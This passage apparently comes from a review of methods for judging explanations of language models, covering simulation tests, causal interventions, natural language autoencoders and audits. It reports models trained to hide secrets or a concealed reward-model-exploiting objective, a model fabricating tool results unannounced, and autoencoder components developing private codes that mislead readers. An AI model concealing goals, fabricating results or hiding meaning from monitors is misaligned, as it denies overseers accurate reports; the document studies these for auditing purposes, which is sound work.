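| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers predict the model, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result on a second model, with different numbers of tool calls, and after a long automated search for better prompts.

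The tools usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 claims where the edit did matter. Sometimes the text was misleading. Gemma once used "xqc" as the name of a Twitch channel that the user had never mentioned, because it had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's text was about famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

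This is a serious but limited negative result for the tools. Similar tools have helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Such a behaviour is often easy to spot because it shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. In the new test, the cause was already in the prompt, and the observer had to work out which part of it mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

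They then tested models' explanations of their own behaviour, using two Qwen models and five observers ranging from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations did not help. After training on the investigators' reports, the models wrote explanations that improved the weakest observers' predictions and worsened the strongest observers'. The trained models confidently named specific edits that would change their behaviour, but were often wrong. Presumably, weak observers could still benefit because their own guesses were even less accurate, while strong observers' own guesses were more accurate than the explanations.

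### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. This seems likely. A patient record in the earlier study had only a few features, so an explanation that named the two or three most important ones was relevant to almost any change. A long conversation can contain dozens of possible causes of the model's behavior, so an explanation may be right about one of them and have nothing to do with the edit in question.

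The choice of cases probably mattered too. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, where the most natural explanation is most likely to be wrong. Their observers also read the model's full response, while those in the earlier study saw only its answer, so an explanation could add less.

The original Qwen models' explanations failed to help even weak observers, so the strength of the observers can't account for the whole difference. Other Qwen models did well in the earlier study, so the cause isn't simply that Qwen models explain themselves badly. The range from 6% to 43% across that study's datasets also suggests that how useful explanations are depends heavily on the subject.

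The two studies also reach different results on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This experiment tested prediction, not explanation, so it doesn't directly contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found. But it is another reason not to read much into that advantage.

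### When a better prediction is not a better explanation

The simplest way to cheat on the test is to include the answer in the explanation. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's predicted output, so people in a forward test could just read it off. A heat map could also reveal the output, though less openly, by always highlighting the top left corner when the output is "wolf". Researchers can prevent this by asking people to predict the model's output on a different input from the one explained.

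However, an explanation can still give away facts that help with the new question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then used other questions about the same passages as follow-ups. The models' step-by-step reasoning raised an LLM judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written after the answer. But one model's reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. This gave the judge information about the passage rather than about how the model reads.

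Swapping explanations between models gives a rough estimate of this effect. The Llama model's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. Studies of simulatability should include another model's explanation as a second baseline, because comparing only with no explanation cannot isolate this part of the gain.

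A true explanation can also fail the test. Suppose a model gives the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, and an observer infers that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer no. Chen and colleagues, who give this example, point out that this answer is consistent with the explanation. The observer's prediction was wrong because she didn't know how the model classifies pigs.

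The score also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the comment model flags any comment containing one of forty words, and an explanation correctly lists them. A new moderator's accuracy might rise from 60% to 90%, for an NSG of 0.75. A colleague who has worked with the model for a year might already be at 90% and stay there, for an NSG of zero, even though the explanation is equally true for both. A list of the model's parameters would be perfectly accurate and help neither moderator. NSG is therefore better understood as a measure of how useful an explanation is to a particular observer than of whether it is true.

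A false explanation can still lead to correct predictions if the test doesn't change the real cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning said that the show had been a big hit. Someone who believed this would probably predict its choice correctly if a researcher changed the other shows or asked for a poem instead of a story. But the show was first on the list, and when an investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

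More varied edits can expose mistakes like that one, but they can't always show what happens inside a model. One comment model might check each comment against a list of forty words, while another computes a score for how hostile each word usually is and happens to flag the same forty. The explanation "It checks a list of forty words" would help an observer predict both models equally well, although it is false of the second.

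## Judging an explanation by intervening in the model

By changing the models' internals, a researcher can distinguish the comment model that checks a list from the one that scores hostility, even though both flag the same forty words. If she finds the number that represents the hostility of "fool" in the scoring model and raises it above the threshold, that model starts to flag "fool". She can't do this with the list model because it has no such number.

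Under the intervention standard, an explanation is correct if changing what it describes changes the model's output in the way the explanation implies. Predicting when a feature is active is not enough, because the rest of the model may not use that feature.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Most people would accept that the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, since that is how they would do it. But the model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The researchers tested this in four steps:

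1. They built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million more readable features, and traced which features contributed to "Austin".
2. They grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effect of any intervention.
3. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it finish the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
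4. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had only memorised the answer, without using the Texas features, swapping them should have left "Austin" in place. So the experiment could have refuted the two-step explanation, which nearly everyone finds convincing. The result doesn't rule out memorisation altogether, and Lindsey and colleagues think a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two steps.

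Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard, but note that the features belong to the replacement model. If that model differs too much from the original, the explanation may describe only the replacement. This objection is weaker because Lindsey and colleagues observed the effects in the original model's answers, and a poor replacement would tend to predict effects that didn't appear there.

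In a similar experiment on a Llama model, some labels did fail. *ADAG* (2026) asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and then steered each labelled group of features. Many groups had labels about other states and their capitals but hardly affected the output. For example, the model still gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when "western state capitals" was steered. Steering "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Someone who read only the labels could easily have judged both groups relevant.

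### Swapping one step of a calculation

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a general method. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using and guesses where in the network each intermediate result is. She then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input (the source), saving the activations at the chosen location, and inserting them while the network processes another input (the base).

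Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$, stores the result at location $L$, and then adds $z$. For the base input $(1,2,3)$, the network normally outputs 6. For the source input $(4,5,6)$, $x+y$ is 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's activations at $L$ with the source's should change the output to $9+3=12$.

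An answer of 12 would not be conclusive, though, because a location that held $y+z$ or $x+z$ would also produce it. The source $(4,0,9)$ separates these possibilities:

| What location $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 12 | 7 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 10 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 13 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

So the method requires the algorithm and the network to match on every pair of inputs. Let $C^{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the algorithm's output for base $b$ when its variable $V$ is set to the value it has for source $s$. Let $N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output for $b$ when the activations at $L$ are copied from its run on $s$. If $C^{V\leftarrow s}(b) = N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ for every $b$ and $s$, and the same holds for the algorithm's other intermediate variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction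 of the network, meaning a simpler description in which every intervention has the same effect as its counterpart in the network.

Perfect matches are rare in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N^{L\leftarrow s}(b) = C^{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

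where $D$ is the set of tested pairs and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but has an IIA of only 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and 6 of the 32 interventions gave the wrong output. The network gets the right answers, but not quite in the way the algorithm does.

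A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations and swaps values along directions in the rotated space instead of the values of individual neurons.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used this method to test a real version of the addition example, in which GPT-2 small had learned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, the numbers still seemed to be separate. In layers 5 to 11, every hypothesis about a partial sum reached only intermediate accuracy, so the network apparently does not add in distinct steps. The hypothesis that the chosen location held the *whole* sum scored perfectly in every layer, including the early ones where nothing seemed to have been added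 yet. Presumably, copying enough of the source's state makes the network finish the source's calculation. A perfect IIA is therefore weak evidence about where a step happens if the swap copies nearly everything that affects the answer.

### Descriptions that predict activity but not effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied the same test to GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2 XL. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The experiments used similar tasks that depended on numbers, verb tenses and places.

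One neuron might be too small a part of the model to matter, so the researchers swapped whole groups, starting with the neurons whose descriptions of the relevant concept had the highest simulation scores. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. The descriptions of number neurons did somewhat better.

When the researchers instead chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words, the effects were much larger, which showed that the relevant neurons did exist. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-4's descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered, even though they scored well at predicting activations. The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron was enough, so part of the problem may be that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe.

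Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap for SAE features, which were supposed to be better units. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something to the other. Some SAE features were strongly active for one particular name, but removing fifteen of them at once still left the model right on 98% of the prompts. More selective features tended to have less effect, with a correlation of −0.56. Rewording the prompts also weakened the features' effects substantially, even where their pattern of activity did not change.

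However, an explanation can be correct even when an intervention based on it fails. Removing the name features did reduce the model's preference for the right name, but not enough to change most answers. A model can use a feature and also have other ways of reaching the same answer. Removing the feature tests whether it is necessary, which is a stronger claim than most descriptions make.

### Describing a feature by its effects

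Activation tests can also underrate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common. Its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing. The feature's effect can be described in one word, "reputation", but describing the inputs that activate it would require working out why the model expects such a word.

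For such features, Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring. They cut a passage off at the first token on which the feature is active and have the model continue it by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how likely the description is to be the right account of what was amplified. The score is the average rise in the logarithm of that probability:

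$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big],$$

where $z$ is the description, $i$ is text written with the intervention, and $g$ is text written without it. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after the normal text and 10% after the altered text, that pair contributes $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

A very strong intervention on a feature can make a model repeat the same word, and that output is easy to describe regardless of what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. At equal strength, real SAE features scored higher than both features of a random SAE and real features with shuffled descriptions.

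Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. This fits the idea that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. But the two scores tested different descriptions of each feature, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so the result doesn't show that the same description can do badly on one test and well on the other. Amplifying a feature also shows what it can do above its usual strength, which may not be what it does normally.

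### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation may pass every intervention. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results.

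The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also searched separately for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

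The second set of numbers is more dramatic but less relevant here, because those readings did not have to pass interchange interventions. Some of the 159 matches may be compatible with each other, since two explanations that place a value in different layers could both be true if the network passes that value from one layer to the next. But this does not obviously explain the perfect matches with two different algorithms. In a larger set of small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match of the kind Méloux and colleagues counted.

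It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations. But the number rose steeply with network size. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. If two accounts both predict the effects of interventions, someone who wants to control the model can use either. This is reasonable for control, but researchers who settle for it can't claim to know which algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and combining several criteria. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez,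 Wu and colleagues (2026) combine criteria by proposing a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### Limits on the mapping

The rotation used for variables spread over many neurons is a linear mapping between a network and an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the mapping $\phi$ can be any reversible function, however complicated. The researcher converts the activations $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts back with $\phi^{-1}$.

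They proved that, in this case, *any* algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to *any* network that solves it, provided that

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- some setting of each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can itself perform the computation credited to the network and make each swap produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

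This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complex mapping, a simple algorithm for this task reached an IIA of 100% on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. They measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the mapping had not merely memorised its training pairs. With linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect only in trained models.

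A high IIA therefore means little unless the mapping is limited, and the limit must be justified. Linear mappings avoid the trivial result, but there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear test could miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the mapping should be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a different restriction. Each concept must correspond to its own block of learned coordinates, and intervening on the block must correspond to intervening on the concept.

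Both the mapping and the algorithm have to be simple. A simple mapping alone isn't enough because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, any circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, and that interpretation is useless. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search on a randomised network, as with automated feature descriptions, and to trust only the accuracy that the trained network adds over the randomised one.

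### States the model never enters

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no input would produce. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. When they replaced Texas with something other than a US state, they sometimes had to intervene more strongly to change the answer, and they suggest that the features for these replacements fit less naturally into the mechanism. Interchange interventions carry less of this risk because they insert activations from a real input, but they still combine parts of two runs in a way that may never occur naturally.

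Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about judging explanations by intervention. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. That supports using the explanation to control the model, but a dormant pathway still doesn't explain how the model normally works. Small interventions, and several different ones that all point to the same mechanism, give better evidence than one large intervention.

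The method also guarantees some apparent confirmations. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, so the effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects they predicted. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

### Where human labels return

An intervention needs no annotator to say what the right output is, but a person still decides what to test. Geiger and colleagues' method begins with a hypothesis, which they suggest adapting from linguistics or cognitive science. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidates. If a network uses an algorithm that nobody has thought of, researchers may find only an approximate match with a familiar one. Lindsey and colleagues got useful insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation took a lot of manual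 work to build.

Automated methods are getting better at finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour, which doesn't require naming those parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several such methods. On one test of subject–verb agreement, the new method scored 1.51, compared with at most 1.26 for six others. A higher score means better-chosen parts, but we can't tell from it what those parts represent.

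A person also chooses the name for what the intervention changes. The Dallas experiment shows that something in the model behaves like a variable that researchers can switch to change which capital the model gives. Lindsey and colleagues called one of its values "Texas", but the label "the place whose capital is Austin" would have passed the same test. To distinguish between these labels, researchers could ask the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and make the same swap. If the features stand for Texas and California in general, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

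Further tests can narrow down which name fits a state in the model, but some names are hard to tell apart this way. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which steering a model towards or away from "awareness of being tested" had the expected effects. Steering a state that only represented that a prompt looked artificial would have had the same effects.

The wording of a description can also be unclear. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Someone has to decide what such a description includes before testing it. The researchers suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

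The "insults" feature has the same problem. Amplifying it on a harmless comment might make the comment model flag it, which would show that the feature affects the decision, but that result fits "words common in abusive comments" as well as "insults". Copying the feature's activation from "I'm sure you did your best, as always" into a harmless comment would help to separate the two explanations. The feature is inactive on that remark, so the copy should change nothing. But this counts against "insults" only if someone has already judged the remark to be an insult.

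## Judging explanations by reconstruction and by answers known in advance

Researchers can test an explanation of the comment model without asking anyone which remarks are insults. They can check whether the explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation it describes. They can also try their explanation method on a model whose correct explanation they already know, because they built or trained it to work that way.

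### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the reconstruction standard to ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training works like this:

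1. The researchers record activations from one layer of the model while it reads ordinary text.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and summarises what a language model would need at that point to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The researchers stop using the summaries. The verbalizer now receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes several descriptions.
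4. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate of the activation.
5. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the estimate is to the original, and the reconstructor adjusts to reduce its error. Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times.

Steps 3 to 5 don't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without step 2, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. Step 2 and a penalty for drifting from its results keep the descriptions in English.

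The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstructor's estimate, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor gets the error down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. For three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report final values of about 0.6 to 0.8, up from around 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2.

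These values are less impressive than they look. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for another model, Qwen3-8B, on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. The figures for different models aren't directly comparable, but a verbalizer could evidently score highly by quoting what the model has just read.

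### Findings that other methods confirmed

An NLA can turn up explanations that nobody thought to test, because nobody chooses the concepts in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers came to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

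In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features led to the same conclusion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description indicated that the model had planned this rhyme before it began the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

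These are real successes, and the Russian case is the most convincing because the faulty examples would have existed even if no one had trained an NLA. But confirmation of the explanations came from the training data, the tracing and the steering, and a high FVE could not have provided it.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the FVE measures how well a description identifies a state, when it should measure whether the description is right about what the state does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change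 the score only as far as the new words change the reconstructed activation.

One possible reply is that claims about a state's role do sometimes affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that it leaves open whether the state is a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They seem right about the score, since a false description of the same state could have reconstructed it equally well. The experiment is good evidence that the state matters, but that evidence comes from intervening in the model.

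Denamganaï (2026) proves the objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbalizer for the comment model swapped the words "insult" and "compliment" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a moderator reading the descriptions would take each one to mean the opposite. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean.

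Real NLAs start from English summaries, which makes such a wholesale swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so their reconstructors weren't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But false claims can persist even without a hidden code. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible claims reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

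### Judging each claim separately

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses to test by other means.

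In the Claude NLAs, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat as the reconstruction score rose, though it should have fallen if the score favoured true claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that further training of NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models made the descriptions more useful for predicting the models' behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

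Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposed in July 2026 to audit each claim separately instead of scoring the whole description. An auditor changes one claim to a false alternative, such as "red" to "blue", leaves the rest alone, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of the description $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, the claim counts as grounded when

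$$\tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. The auditor also checks whether the claim is true. A claim can be true without being grounded, if the verbalizer guessed well, and it can be grounded without being true.

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims by a publicly released NLA for a Qwen model. Its descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the specific claims were grounded. The true share is probably higher, because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a separate check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if it missed grounded claims at that rate, the great majority of the specific claims would be ungrounded. Much of the problem is that the activation contains the gist but not the details, so the verbalizer conveys the gist and fills in the rest.

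Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions still help someone reject a false account. For each of about 95 conversations, one model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two false claims, and another model acted as judge and ranked them. A score of 0% means the ranking was no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means it was perfect. A judge that read the NLA's description scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, while a judge that read the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for matching an account to its conversation, which is the kind of task that reconstruction trains.

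Šekrst and Geld want every NLA description split into two fields, one for what identifies the state and one for what the state supposedly does. Anything in the second field would remain a hypothesis until an intervention supported it. They also want researchers to report the share of checkable claims that are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. These rules are sensible, but they don't help much in the cases that matter most. For example, an auditor who suspects a hidden objective may have no independent way to confirm an NLA's description of it.

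### Tasks with a known solution

Researchers can check how far to trust such claims by testing a method on cases where they already know the answer. The cleanest cases are artificial. A researcher can compile a short program directly into a network's parameters, so that the program is the correct explanation, or train a small model on data she generated herself.

Dingeto used small models that read stories made by filling slots in a template, which fixed the facts an activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. One such code described a slot the model had not yet read, so it could not have been describing anything in the activation. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the dependence on false claims mostly disappeared, while true claims stayed grounded.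 Dingeto could see this failure because the exact answers were known, but replacing the reconstructor also works as a check when nobody knows them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a real language model on a task that earlier research had already explained. GPT-2 small had to complete the same kind of sentence as in Munigety's experiment, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier experiments suggested that the model keeps track of three things: the name it should give (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of them came first. Since Makelov and colleagues generated the sentences, they knew all three values for each one and could compute the features directly. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is

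$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the average activation $a$ over sentences whose answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences. To make the model behave as if the answer were Anna, they subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Anna}}$. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the activation from a real sentence about Anna.

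These supervised features set a benchmark for SAEs, which must find features without being given the three values. Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to change two SAE features and did not require any feature to match a supervised one, because an SAE might divide up the information differently and still be useful. The oldest type of SAE did much worse than the supervised features. Two newer types came close, especially when the researchers chose the features that best produced the edit instead of those whose activity best matched the name.

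An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse on these edits. But Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones on automated descriptions. So a test against a known solution can reveal differences that don't show up in description scores.

However, the better results came from SAEs trained on sentences from this one task. The older type did worse still when trained on general web text, which is how researchers normally train SAEs. The benchmark is also only as good as the choice of the three values. Makelov and colleagues took them from earlier interventions in the same model, but there would be no such list for a task that nobody has explained. They name the need to choose the values as a central limitation.

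### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a language model to hide something, then test whether an explanation method finds it. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In the simplest case, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to 12 of these models, made by training each of four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the model's secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Models with the same base were given exactly the same text, so the verbalizer's information about the word must have come from the activations, not the conversation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)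 instead had NLAs describe the difference between the activations of the trained model and its base model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and find the root cause of its behavior.

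Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA helped agents connect the model's odd habits to the idea of reward-model bias, but agents that used it didn't find significantly more of those habits.

The known answer may have made this audit easier, though. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

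### Better reconstruction, worse audits

Bazzani and Mossing built three tests that resemble questions an auditor might ask about a model. All of them use Qwen3-8B, and none requires training a secret into it:

- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA reads activations from blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English. Can a judge tell from its descriptions how old the blogger was, when the author wrote the book, or what the learner's native language was? Records supply the answers.
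- **Misleading hints.** The model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a *wrong* option marked. If it answers wrongly, was the mark the cause? The researchers find out by removing the mark and asking again.
- **Fabrication.** The model has to look something up with a broken tool, and invents the result without saying so. Do the descriptions indicate that the result is invented?

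The latent-knowledge test gave the clearest result in favour of NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 ways, giving it either the text or the NLA's descriptions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Apparently its activations contained information that it didn't use when asked directly. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to it might not need the NLA for these questions.

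The fabrication test had a false alarm rate of only about 1% on transcripts without fabrication, but its results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to compare versions of the NLA.

They also followed the scores through 500 rounds of reconstruction training, averaged over 12 runs. Reconstruction improved throughout, and every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the score for recovering secret words kept rising for most of the training, while the scores for hints and bloggers' ages stayed about the same. The score for dating books fell, as did one for naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem.

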